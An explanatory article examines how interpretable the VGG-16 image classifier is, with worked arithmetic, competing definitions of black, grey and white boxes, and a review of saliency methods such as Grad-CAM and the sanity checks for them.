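# Are convolutional networks such as VGG black boxes or grey boxes? What can be understood inside them, and inside text and speech models

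## The VGG networks and what training leaves unexplained

VGG is a family of neural networks that sort photographs into classes such as goldfish, kit fox and mousetrap. The name stands for the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained versions with 11 to 19 layers to find out how much depth alone improves recognition. Researchers now call the two best versions VGG-16 and VGG-19, after their number of layers. The Oxford team came second in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its entry's top five guesses missed the right class for 7.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 6.7 per cent for the winner, Google's GoogLeNet.

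The Oxford team put its two best networks online, and anyone can still download VGG-16 and read every number in it. A training procedure adjusted those numbers until most of the network's answers were right. Nobody wrote rules for telling a kit fox from a husky, so the numbers come without an explanation. This is why people often call such networks black boxes, loosely meaning systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

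### From pixels to class scores

VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input is 150,528 numbers. They pass through 13 convolutional layers and then 3 fully connected layers.

A convolutional layer works with filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights, and in VGG-16 the grid always measures 3 by 3. The computer lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. Here is a patch from the edge of a bright area, in a single colour, beside a filter made up for the purpose:

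```
  patch          filter
9   9   1      1   0  -1
9   9   1      1   0  -1
9   9   1      1   0  -1
```

Each row gives 9 × 1 + 9 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 8, so the three rows give 24. Adding the bias of −4 gives 20. On the mirror image of the patch, with the dark column on the left, the same filter gives −24 − 4 = −28, and on an evenly bright patch it gives −4. The rectifier then replaces every negative number with zero, so only the first patch keeps a number above zero. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right.

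The layer repeats this sum at every position of the image, which produces a map of where the pattern occurs. A border of zeros around the image lets the filter be centred on the outermost pixels too, so the map keeps the full 224 by 224 positions. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 maps. Each filter has three 3 by 3 grids, one for each colour. In the second layer, each filter has 64 grids, one for each map from the first.

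In a convolutional layer, a *unit* is one of these channels, which applies one filter and its bias at every position. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron, which computes one weighted sum. An *activation* is a number a unit outputs for a given input, such as the 20 above. A convolutional unit has one activation for each position.

After every two or three convolutional layers, VGG-16 shrinks the maps by pooling. It divides each map into squares of 2 by 2 positions and keeps only the largest activation in each square. Five rounds of pooling take the maps from 224 by 224 down to 7 by 7, while the number of maps grows from 64 to 512. Each position in the later maps also depends on a larger part of the photograph. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) calculated that an activation in the first layer depends on a square 3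 pixels wide, and one in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3 (the third layer of the fifth block), on a square 196 pixels wide.

Simonyan and Zisserman stacked small filters partly because a stack can cover the same area as one layer of larger filters with fewer weights. Three 3 by 3 layers in a row cover the same area as one 7 by 7 layer. With C maps going in and C coming out, the stack needs 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C². The stack also applies the rectifier three times instead of once, which lets it compute more complicated functions. When they replaced pairs of 3 by 3 layers in one of their networks with single 5 by 5 layers, its error rate rose by 7 percentage points.

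The last pooling step leaves 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with a separate weight for every one of these numbers. The second fully connected layer also has 4,096 units, and the last has 1,000, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### 138 million parameters

The network's parameters are its weights and biases. The first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,792 parameters. Conv5_3 has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights and 512 biases, or 2,359,808 parameters. The totals for the whole network are as follows.

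| Part of VGG-16 | Layers | Positions in each map | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 38,720 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 221,440 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 1,475,328 |
| Block 4 | 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 5,899,776 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 7,079,424 |
| First fully connected layer | 1 | – | 4,096 | 102,764,544 |
| Second fully connected layer | 1 | – | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
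| Third fully connected layer | 1 | – | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |
| Total | 16 | | | 138,357,544 |

The layer listing published by the University of Waikato gives the same total. About 89 per cent of the parameters are in the three fully connected layers, with 74 per cent in the first alone. The 13 convolutional layers, which contain most of the units that researchers have tried to interpret, have fewer than 15 million parameters between them. They need so few because each filter is applied at every position in the image.

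### How training sets the numbers

Training starts with largely random weights and a set of labelled photographs, 1.3 million for VGG. For each photograph, the network assigns a probability to every class, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the answer was. VGG's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

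The next step is to find out how each parameter affected the loss. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. A procedure called backpropagation works from the last layer back to the first and yields the gradients for all 138 million parameters in one pass. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight has a gradient of 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. (The same procedure can also compute how a class score changes with each pixel, which makes gradients useful for inspecting a network after training.)

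Simonyan and Zisserman repeated this step 370,000 times, using 256 photographs each time, so the network went through the whole collection 74 times. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

A much smaller example shows that training supplies weights but not an explanation of what they do. In *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the filter has just two weights. The chapter first sets them by hand to 1 and −1, which makes an edge detector, and records its output on a black-and-white image. It then starts again from random weights and runs gradient descent using only the image and the recorded output. After ten rounds, one version of the program arrives at 1.04 and −0.93. Nothing in the training code refers to edges, so the reader recognizes the result as an edge detector only because the chapter had already built one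 by hand.

VGG's training labels specify only what the last layer should output, so the thousands of units in between have no target. Training can produce any setting of those units that lowers the loss, including one that relies on something other than the object named in the label. Yu and colleagues found a likely example when they projected VGG-16's activations back into pixels. For a photograph that the network labelled "mousetrap", only the head of a mouse remained at the last layer. Mice and mousetraps often appear in the same pictures, so a mouse is good evidence for the label. Yu and colleagues inferred this from a handful of reconstructed images, which are suggestive but don't test what the network depends on.

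There is also no single set of weights to explain. The VGG-16 that comes with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, has the Oxford architecture, but PyTorch's developers trained it from scratch with a simpler procedure. Other researchers have trained the same architecture on photographs of scenes instead of objects. A finding about a particular unit applies to one set of weights, and researchers have to check it again in any other.

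### Why later filters cannot be read like the first

The first layer is easier to interpret than the others. Its filters have three weights at each position, one each for red, green and blue, so they can be rescaled and displayed as small colour images. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) explains that each filter acts as a template, so among patches of equal overall strength, the one that looks most like the filter gives the largest sum. In AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, the 96 first-layer filters measure 11 by 11 pixels and show slanted edges and pairs of opposing colours such as blue and orange. VGG's filters are only 3 by 3, so their images are coarser, but they can be interpreted in the same way.

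Displaying a filter's weights as a colour picture stops working at the second layer. A second-layer filter in VGG-16 has 64 numbers at each position, and a colour image has only three channels. The weights could be printed as 64 small grey pictures, each showing how the filter weighs the activations of one first-layer unit, but to read a picture one must already know what that unit responds to. By conv5_3, a single filter has 4,608 weights, which apply to units twelve layers removed from the pixels. Shahroudnejad reproduces second-layer weights from another small network, displayed in the same way as first-layer weights, and the patterns are not understandable.

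Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that anyone can observe every weight, activation and gradient in an artificial network, and that neuroscientists would love to have comparable access to a brain. The hard part is working out what the values represent. The researchers compare this to reverse engineering a compiled program, which has been translated into machine instructions and lacks the names and comments its programmer used. If anything, VGG is harder to decipher, since a compiled program once had a readable version and VGG never did. One photograph produces 13.6 million activations and takes 15.5 billion multiplications and additions, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg16.tv_in1k*, so a complete printout would be accurate but useless to a reader.

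Researchers look instead for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents in one unit or a combination of units. One reason to expect them comes from Yu and colleagues, who grouped image patches by the activations they produced in VGG-16. In conv4_1, patches grouped together shared a texture, such as fur or water, or a simple shape. In conv5_3, they showed the same kind of thing, such as car parts, insects or dogs' faces. To test whether the network relies on a unit, researchers use *ablation*, in which they switch off part of the network, for instance by setting a unit's activations to zero, and see how the output changes.

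### VGG as an object of study and as a tool

VGG was a natural subject for this kind of work because its weights were public, its design is a plain sequence of layers with one filter size throughout, and its activations proved useful well beyond the contest. Simonyan and Zisserman removed the last layer, fed the remaining 4,096 activations to a simple classifier, and reached 85 per cent on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes. The previous best was 77.6 per cent. According to the course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, VGG's activations beat GoogLeNet's on several tasks when reused this way, and VGG was for a time researchers' preferred source of image features.

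VGG is long out of date as a classifier. ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2015, added connections that skip layers, and vision transformers later stopped relying on convolution and processed each image as a set of patches. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet as 71.6 per cent, compared with 80.9 for ResNet-50, which has under a fifth of the parameters, and 88.6 for the best vision transformer on the list.

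People still use VGG to compare images. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting, began when Gatys and colleagues found that VGG's activations can separate an image's content from its style. The activations record what is where in the photograph. For style, the method takes each pair of units in a layer, multiplies their activations position by position and adds up the products. The resulting table, the Gram matrix, shows which units tend to be active together, but not where. A program then adjusts an image until its activations match the photograph's and its Gram matrices match the painting's. *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026) describes a version for phones that takes content from VGG-16's layer conv3_3 and style from four layers between conv1_2 and conv4_3. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*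 (2026) uses Gram matrices from VGG-19 to generate textures for comparing networks with human perception.

The other main use is to measure how similar two images are. LPIPS, a measure described in *CLPIPS* (2026), feeds both images through a network such as VGG and adds up the differences between their activations at several layers. Activations match human judgements of similarity better than raw pixels do. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value but hardly changes what a person sees. Developers of image generators use such distances in training to penalize output that looks unlike the target. LPIPS with VGG-16 was still one of the baselines in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), alongside features from two newer networks, and *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) uses VGG to sharpen low-resolution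 images.

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found that, among modern networks, the more accurate classifiers were worse at predicting which images people see as similar. The test used a collection of human judgements in which people saw an image patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. A network scores points when its distances agree with their choices. Guessing scores 50, and the ceiling is 73.9 because people disagree among themselves. VGG scores 67.0, the best hand-designed formula 63.8, and even a network with random weights 64.3. ResNet-18 scored 68.5, while the far more accurate EfficientNet-B5 scored only 67.2. The highest scores came from shallow networks whose training had stopped after a few passes through the photographs. *The challenge of representation learning* (Günther,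 Marelli and Petilli, 2023) likewise found that later networks predicted human similarity judgements no better than two networks from 2014 and 2015.

VGG scores no better than EfficientNet-B5, so these results show that newer classifiers have not clearly beaten it, not that it is the best choice. It is unknown why more accurate classifiers do not always judge similarity more like humans. Kumar and colleagues tested two explanations, that the better classifiers were less sensitive to distortions and that they relied more on fine detail, but neither held up.

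## What "black box", "grey box" and "white box" mean

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a lender may keep a simple scoring formula secret. All of VGG is available to download, but nobody can fully explain how it tells a kit fox from a husky.

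The colour of the box can describe either how much of the inside a person can inspect or how much of it people understand. Much of the argument about whether neural networks are black boxes or white boxes comes from people switching between these two meanings.

### Access to the inside

The access sense comes from software testing. A black-box tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A white-box tester also reads the source code, and so can write a test for every branch. A grey-box tester knows part of the program's internal structure, perhaps from design documents.

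*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the same terms to audits, in which outsiders check an AI system for risks. It adds two kinds of access. "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run any process they like on the system but not copy its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the system and uses it.

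| Access | What auditors can use | Examples of what they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Outputs for inputs they choose | Run test sets, search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey box | Some internal information, such as certain activations or output probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white box | The whole system, but no copy of the parameters | Compute gradients, study activations, train the system further |
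| White box | The whole system, parameters included | All of the above, and copy the parameters |
| Outside the box | Training data, code, documentation | Check the data and the development process |

On this scale VGG is a white box. Its users have every weight, can compute every activation and gradient, and can train the network further. They also have much of the outside-the-box information, because Simonyan and Zisserman described their training procedure and used photographs from a public contest. But if a company offered VGG as a web service that returned only the top label, it would be a black box to the company's customers.

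Testing a system only from the outside can miss a lot because, as Casper and colleagues point out, there are far too many possible inputs to try. Each of VGG-16's 150,528 input numbers can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Testers have to pick a few, and what they find depends on what they pick. If VGG recognizes mousetraps by the mouse, as Yu and colleagues' reconstructions suggested, it will still pass a test whose photographs show mice next to the traps.

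Google took a different view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable if "performance" just means how often VGG is right, since the simplest way to measure that is to run VGG on labelled photographs. The weights become useful for finding out why VGG is right, and whether it will still be right on photographs unlike those in the test.

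### Grey-box models in engineering

Engineers also use "grey box" in another sense, to describe where a model came from. In system identification, the practice of building mathematical models of physical systems from measurements, a white-box model comes entirely from theory, while a black-box model comes from fitting a general-purpose formula to data. A grey-box model takes its form from theory and gets the missing numbers from data.

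Suppose a cup of coffee at 90 °C is cooling in a room at 20 °C. By Newton's law of cooling, the gap between the two temperatures shrinks by the same proportion every minute, so after t minutes the coffee is at 20 + 70e^(−kt) degrees. The law does not give the value of k, which depends on the cup. If a thermometer reads 55 °C after 10 minutes, the gap has halved from 70 degrees to 35, so k is ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.069. The model then predicts 37.5 °C after 20 minutes.

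VGG is near the black-box end of this scale because its design includes no knowledge of particular objects, such as foxes or mousetraps, and all its parameters came from fitting. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of its weights, whereas the engineer knew what k stood for before measuring it. The design does include some general assumptions, mainly that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it occurs.

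A model's place on this scale depends only on how people built it, so studying a network after training doesn't change its place. Someone who calls VGG a grey box because researchers partly understand it is using the term differently from an engineer.

### Lipton's three tests

Understanding is harder to grade than access. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He separated three properties that might make a model transparent. A very small network helps to show what each of them requires. It has two inputs, x and y, which are each either 0 or 1, and three units:

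```
a      = max(0, x + y)
b      = max(0, x + y - 1)
output = max(0, a - 2b)
```

The output is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which Lipton takes to mean working through every calculation in a reasonable time. The small network is simulatable because its output takes only a few seconds to work out. If both inputs are 1, then a is 2, b is 1 and the output is 0. VGG-16 is not simulatable under any reasonable limit, because its 15.5 billion multiplications and additions for one photograph would take a person about 490 years at one per second, without a break. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human thought leave room to disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

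This test depends more on a model's size than on its type. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people often regard trees as easy to interpret. Researchers still use his tests. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of the decision trees in its model comparison to keep them simulatable.

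A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the small network, unit a counts how many inputs are on, unit b is 1 only if both are on, and the output unit subtracts b twice to cancel a count of two. VGG is only partly decomposable. Each of its inputs is the strength of one colour at one point, and people can read the first-layer filters. Yu and colleagues' patch groups suggest that later layers respond to things such as fur or dogs' faces, but this falls far short of explaining each parameter.

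Lipton also warns that a weight's apparent meaning can change with the other inputs in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so a model that leaves out age can make the vaccine look harmful. Weights in VGG have the same problem, because each one contributes to a sum with hundreds or thousands of others and its effect depends on theirs.

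Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* to describe how well people understand the training procedure. For linear models, they can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data they haven't seen yet. They have no such proof for VGG, although they know every step of gradient descent, and retraining it from different random weights gives a different network. Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand why the procedures for training neural networks worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

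*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, however, calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. VGG passes this test because the test requires only access to the process. It fails Lipton's version, since he introduced the term to describe understanding.

The definitions also differ on how the tests are related. In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This holds because the survey's simulatability test is stricter and requires that a person can reason about the model as a whole. If the test required only arithmetic, a person could work through the small network correctly without noticing that a is a count.

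Lipton adds that humans fail all three tests. People explain their decisions, but perhaps through a different process from the one that produced them. He calls such explanations *post hoc* and includes heat maps among them, which mark the parts of an image that a method credits with a decision. Post hoc explanations can be informative without revealing the mechanism, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the network computes. Rudin would avoid this problem by building models that people can read from the start.

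### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed another distinction, between three levels of understanding a system. The *computational* level covers what the system does and what for. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The *implementation* level covers the machinery that carries out those steps. A shop till, for example, adds up prices. It might store them in decimal or binary, and add them digit by digit or in some other way. The machinery might be gears or transistors. Two tills with the same purpose and the same kind of transistors can still use different methods.

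For VGG, the top level is the task of assigning one of 1,000 labels to a photograph, and the bottom level is the arithmetic of filters, rectifiers and pooling. People know both, but they know much less about the algorithmic level between them. To recognize a fox, the network might find ears and a muzzle and check how they are arranged, or it might add up evidence from patches of fur anywhere in the picture. Either method is compatible with the same task and arithmetic.

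Even the top level is not fully certain. Simonyan and Zisserman knew which labels they wanted for the training photographs, but many functions give nearly the same answers on those photographs and different answers on others. In the 2018 version of his article, Lipton describes a collection of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call every orange object a basketball and still score well on images held back from the same collection. Its trainers would know its intended purpose and all of its arithmetic, but they would still be surprised when it called a pumpkin a basketball.

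### Whether open weights make a network a white box

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the claim that networks are black boxes. They argue that people know the structure of these networks because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which function they are supposed to approximate. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to present such systems as mysterious, and they think the talk of mystery helps to sell AI. They add that experts understand pendulums and databases even though nobody can fully predict or control those either.

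Unpredictable behaviour doesn't make a system mysterious. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, moves chaotically, but physicists know its equations and don't regard it as a black box. VGG isn't even unpredictable in that sense, because anyone can find out its answer for a photograph by running it.

But their list of what people know covers only the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. When researchers say that they don't understand a network, they usually mean the algorithm in between. Simonyan and Zisserman designed VGG's layers, but training set the weights, which determine the algorithm the layers carry out. In the small network, for example, changing the last line to max(0, b) alters only two weights, but the network then computes whether both inputs are on. Someone who knew the layout and the arithmetic, but not the weights, couldn't tell the two versions apart.

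With three units, it's easy to look up the weights and work out the answer. But a group of units can do things that no single unit can. This counts against another of the preprint's arguments, that people who understand one unit should also understand thousands because the rest are more of the same. For example, suppose one unit had to do the small network's original job by computing px + qy + r and comparing the result with a threshold. The result would have to be above the threshold for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and at or below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two results in each pair add up to p + q + 2r. Two numbers above the threshold can't have the same total as two numbers at or below it, so no choice of p, q and r works.

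Three units are enough for that job. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. Understanding a single unit therefore leaves open almost everything about what a large network does. (Whether training finds more than a small part of what is possible in principle is also unknown.)

Guest and colleagues accept that people don't understand the data stored inside a model. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they say that what is new is the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to ImageNet's 14 million in 2018 and nearly everything on the internet in 2025. But networks trained on the same data can behave differently. Kumar and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs differed in which pictures they treated as similar. VGG-16 also can't have stored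 its training photographs whole, because they would fill nearly 200 gigabytes at input size, while its parameters fill about 0.55. The network must have kept some regularities and discarded the rest, and researchers have to study its algorithm to find out which ones it kept.

Robin Hill (2023), in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, also calls deep learning a white box, but for a different reason. She was responding to the claim that nobody understands how large AI models work. She writes that people are puzzled because a network's units don't seem to match the features they would list for a dog, such as a wet nose, ears and fur. She asks why anyone would expect them to, since people may not know which features they use themselves, and might really recognize a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. She thinks the search for meaningful units is misguided, and that networks look mysterious only when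 people try to fit them to familiar concepts.

This is a good reason not to assume that a unit stands for whatever word comes to mind. Researchers can still test whether a unit, or a combination of units, responds to something people recognize, and Yu and colleagues' patch groups are some evidence that combinations do. People can also understand features they would never have listed. Few would mention a bright-to-dark vertical edge when describing a dog, but anyone can learn that a filter detects one.

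Hill's argument raises the question of what counts as an explanation. A complete printout of the arithmetic is an exact explanation of any answer VGG gives. People reject it because they want an explanation in ordinary words, short enough to keep in mind, without arbitrary-looking numbers or irrelevant details. Such an explanation will probably be incomplete. VGG is therefore hard to explain, but everything about it can in principle be found out.

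Nora Belrose, who has led interpretability research at the AI group EleutherAI, uses "white box" in yet another way, to mean that people can read and change everything in an artificial network. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) contrasts this with the limited access people have to brains. Scalp electrodes and brain scanners give only coarse measurements, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Full access to an artificial network lets people use gradient descent to improve it on any criterion they specify, which nobody can do with a child or a pet. Belrose takes this as a reason for optimism about making AI systems behave well. She and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*.

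One reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. So8res (2023) wrote that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what happens inside the model. He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but the slow pace of interpretability research as a reason for doubt.

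Soares is right about understanding, but Belrose and Pope's argument is mainly about control. Gradient descent works even if nobody knows what any unit does. Similarly, someone can tune a radio without knowing how it works, or understand a stone sundial without being able to adjust it. Belrose blurs the difference between control and understanding when she writes that people can "analyze and manipulate" networks as they like with essentially no effort. One gradient step on VGG takes a fraction of a second on modern hardware, but finding out what a small part of a network does can take researchers months.

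The argument about control is also weakened by the fact that gradient descent only improves the criterion people give it. Belrose describes gradient descent as almost impossible to trick, because every part of the network enters into the calculation. But if relying on the mouse helps VGG label mousetraps, training will strengthen that reliance. With full access, people can easily correct this by adding pictures of traps without mice and mice without traps, then training the network again. They first have to discover the problem, either by testing the network on unusual photographs or by looking inside it.

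Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, was tired of the argument and suggested that everyone stop using both terms. He offered two statements about language models that he hoped all sides could accept. First, if a model reliably answers "apple", finding a satisfying explanation for why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably find out why fairly quickly. Second, people can view all of a model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they can't do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes did not think either statement settles how dangerous AI is.

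Both statements apply to VGG, although the first may be too pessimistic for such a small network. A person can accept both and still call the network a black box or a white one, so much of the disagreement was about words. The term "grey box" at least allows for degrees. According to the online magazine Freethink, the computer scientist Anh Nguyen expects that we may settle for a grey box. For VGG, the term can only describe how well we understand the network, because we already have complete access to it.

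## Which parts of an image drive a decision

A heat map makes VGG a little easier to understand by marking the parts of a photograph that led to a single answer. The several methods for computing heat maps can give different results because each defines what matters differently.

### Gradients and grey squares

The Oxford group studied this question a year before it published VGG. Its paper *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but for small changes to a particular photograph, a linear formula closely approximates its score. The weights in that formula are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels.

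To make the map, a program runs the photograph through the network and picks a class, such as "kit fox". It uses the class score from before the softmax, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed. Each pixel has three gradients, one for each colour, and the map shows the largest of them, ignoring minus signs, so gradients of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 give a brightness of 0.3.

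Simonyan and colleagues computed gradient maps for a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than VGG-16. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning system's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but it was trained on the positions of objects as well as their names. Simonyan's network was trained only on the names, yet it had learned a fair amount about where objects were.

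In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded an eight-layer network's predicted label at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The predicted label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face.

Covering parts of an image requires only the network's outputs, so it also works on a system whose internals are inaccessible. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) therefore classes it as a black-box method and gradient maps as a white-box one. Covering is slow, because a 28 by 28 grid of positions takes 784 runs of the network, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. A photograph with a grey square is also unlike the training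 images, so the network may be reacting partly to the square. The paper also describes a later method that blurs parts of the image instead and searches for the smallest blurred area that changes the score the most.

Gradients and grey squares can both miss something important. Suppose a score depends on two inputs as follows:

```
score = 1 - max(0, 1 - x - y)
```

Suppose a score depends on two inputs, x and y, and equals 1 when both are 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting just one input to 0 also leaves the score at 1. A map made from gradients or by removing one input at a time would therefore be blank, even though setting both inputs to 0 lowers the score to 0. A real network could behave like this if, for example, it needed to see only one of a dog's ears to recognize the dog.

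A method called integrated gradients handles this case by raising both inputs together from 0 to 1 and averaging the gradients along the way. Here each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the score. The result depends on the starting point, which is usually a black image.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

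Plain gradient maps are often noisy. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) got much sharper pictures with guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass back through the rectifier. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any unit whose activation was zero, and guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. If a unit has an activation of 3 and the gradient arriving from the layer above is −2, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. This removes the units that count against the chosen class. They point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

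The sharper pictures depended little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "tiger cat" looked almost the same as the map for "boxer".

Their own method, Grad-CAM, works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. One could simply display the layer's most active units, but a unit can be active without affecting the answer. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest unit in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, while the classifier depended more on the wheel. Grad-CAM therefore gives each unit a weight for the chosen class:

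```
weight of unit k = average of the gradients of the class score
                   with respect to unit k's activations
heat map         = max(0, sum over k of (weight of unit k × map of unit k))
```

Here is an example with two units and maps of 2 by 2 positions:

```
          activations     gradients      weight
unit 1      4   0         0.9   0.3        0.5
            3   0         0.5   0.3

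unit 2      0   1        -0.1  -0.3       -0.2
            5   0        -0.3  -0.1
```

In the top left corner the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2. In the bottom left it is only 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5, because unit 2 counts against the class. The top right gives −0.2, which the method sets to 0, and the bottom right gives 0. The heat map is therefore bright in the top left corner and faint below it. In VGG-16 the same calculation uses the 512 maps of conv5_3 and gives a map of 14 by 14 positions, which the program stretches to the size of the photograph.

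Averaging the gradients loses some information. VGG's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so a unit might count for a class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom, which the average would hide. The stretched map can also look more precise than it is. Each position covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph, but an activation in conv5_3 depends on a square 196 pixels wide, so a bright spot on a dog's ear does not prove that the network used only the ear.

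Selvaraju and colleagues compared methods on VGG-16 by using their maps to draw boxes around objects. With five guesses allowed, the error rate was 46.4 per cent for Grad-CAM and 51.5 per cent for gradient maps. They also checked whether the maps agreed with the results of covering patches of the image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, Grad-CAM scored 0.25 and guided backpropagation 0.17. Even Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with covering patches, although both methods are supposed to find the same thing.

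### Scrambling the weights

A heat map that outlines the dog may only be reproducing an outline already in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and made a new map at each stage. By the end, the network retained nothing it had learned, so a map that explains the trained network's answer should have changed completely.

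In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled layers of Inception v3, a later Google network, and compared its maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture however many layers were scrambled, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to add detail. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the pixel values had become random, so pixels that had counted for the class were now as likely to count against it as for it.

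In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained small networks until they had memorized over 95 per cent of them. These networks had learned nothing general about what handwritten digits look like. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

This happens partly because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel by an average gradient. Black pixels are zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of a white digit on a black background always remains visible. Convolution also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single filter and found that it depends on which units near a pixel are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout an even area but changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter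 is random. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled some of the heat maps.

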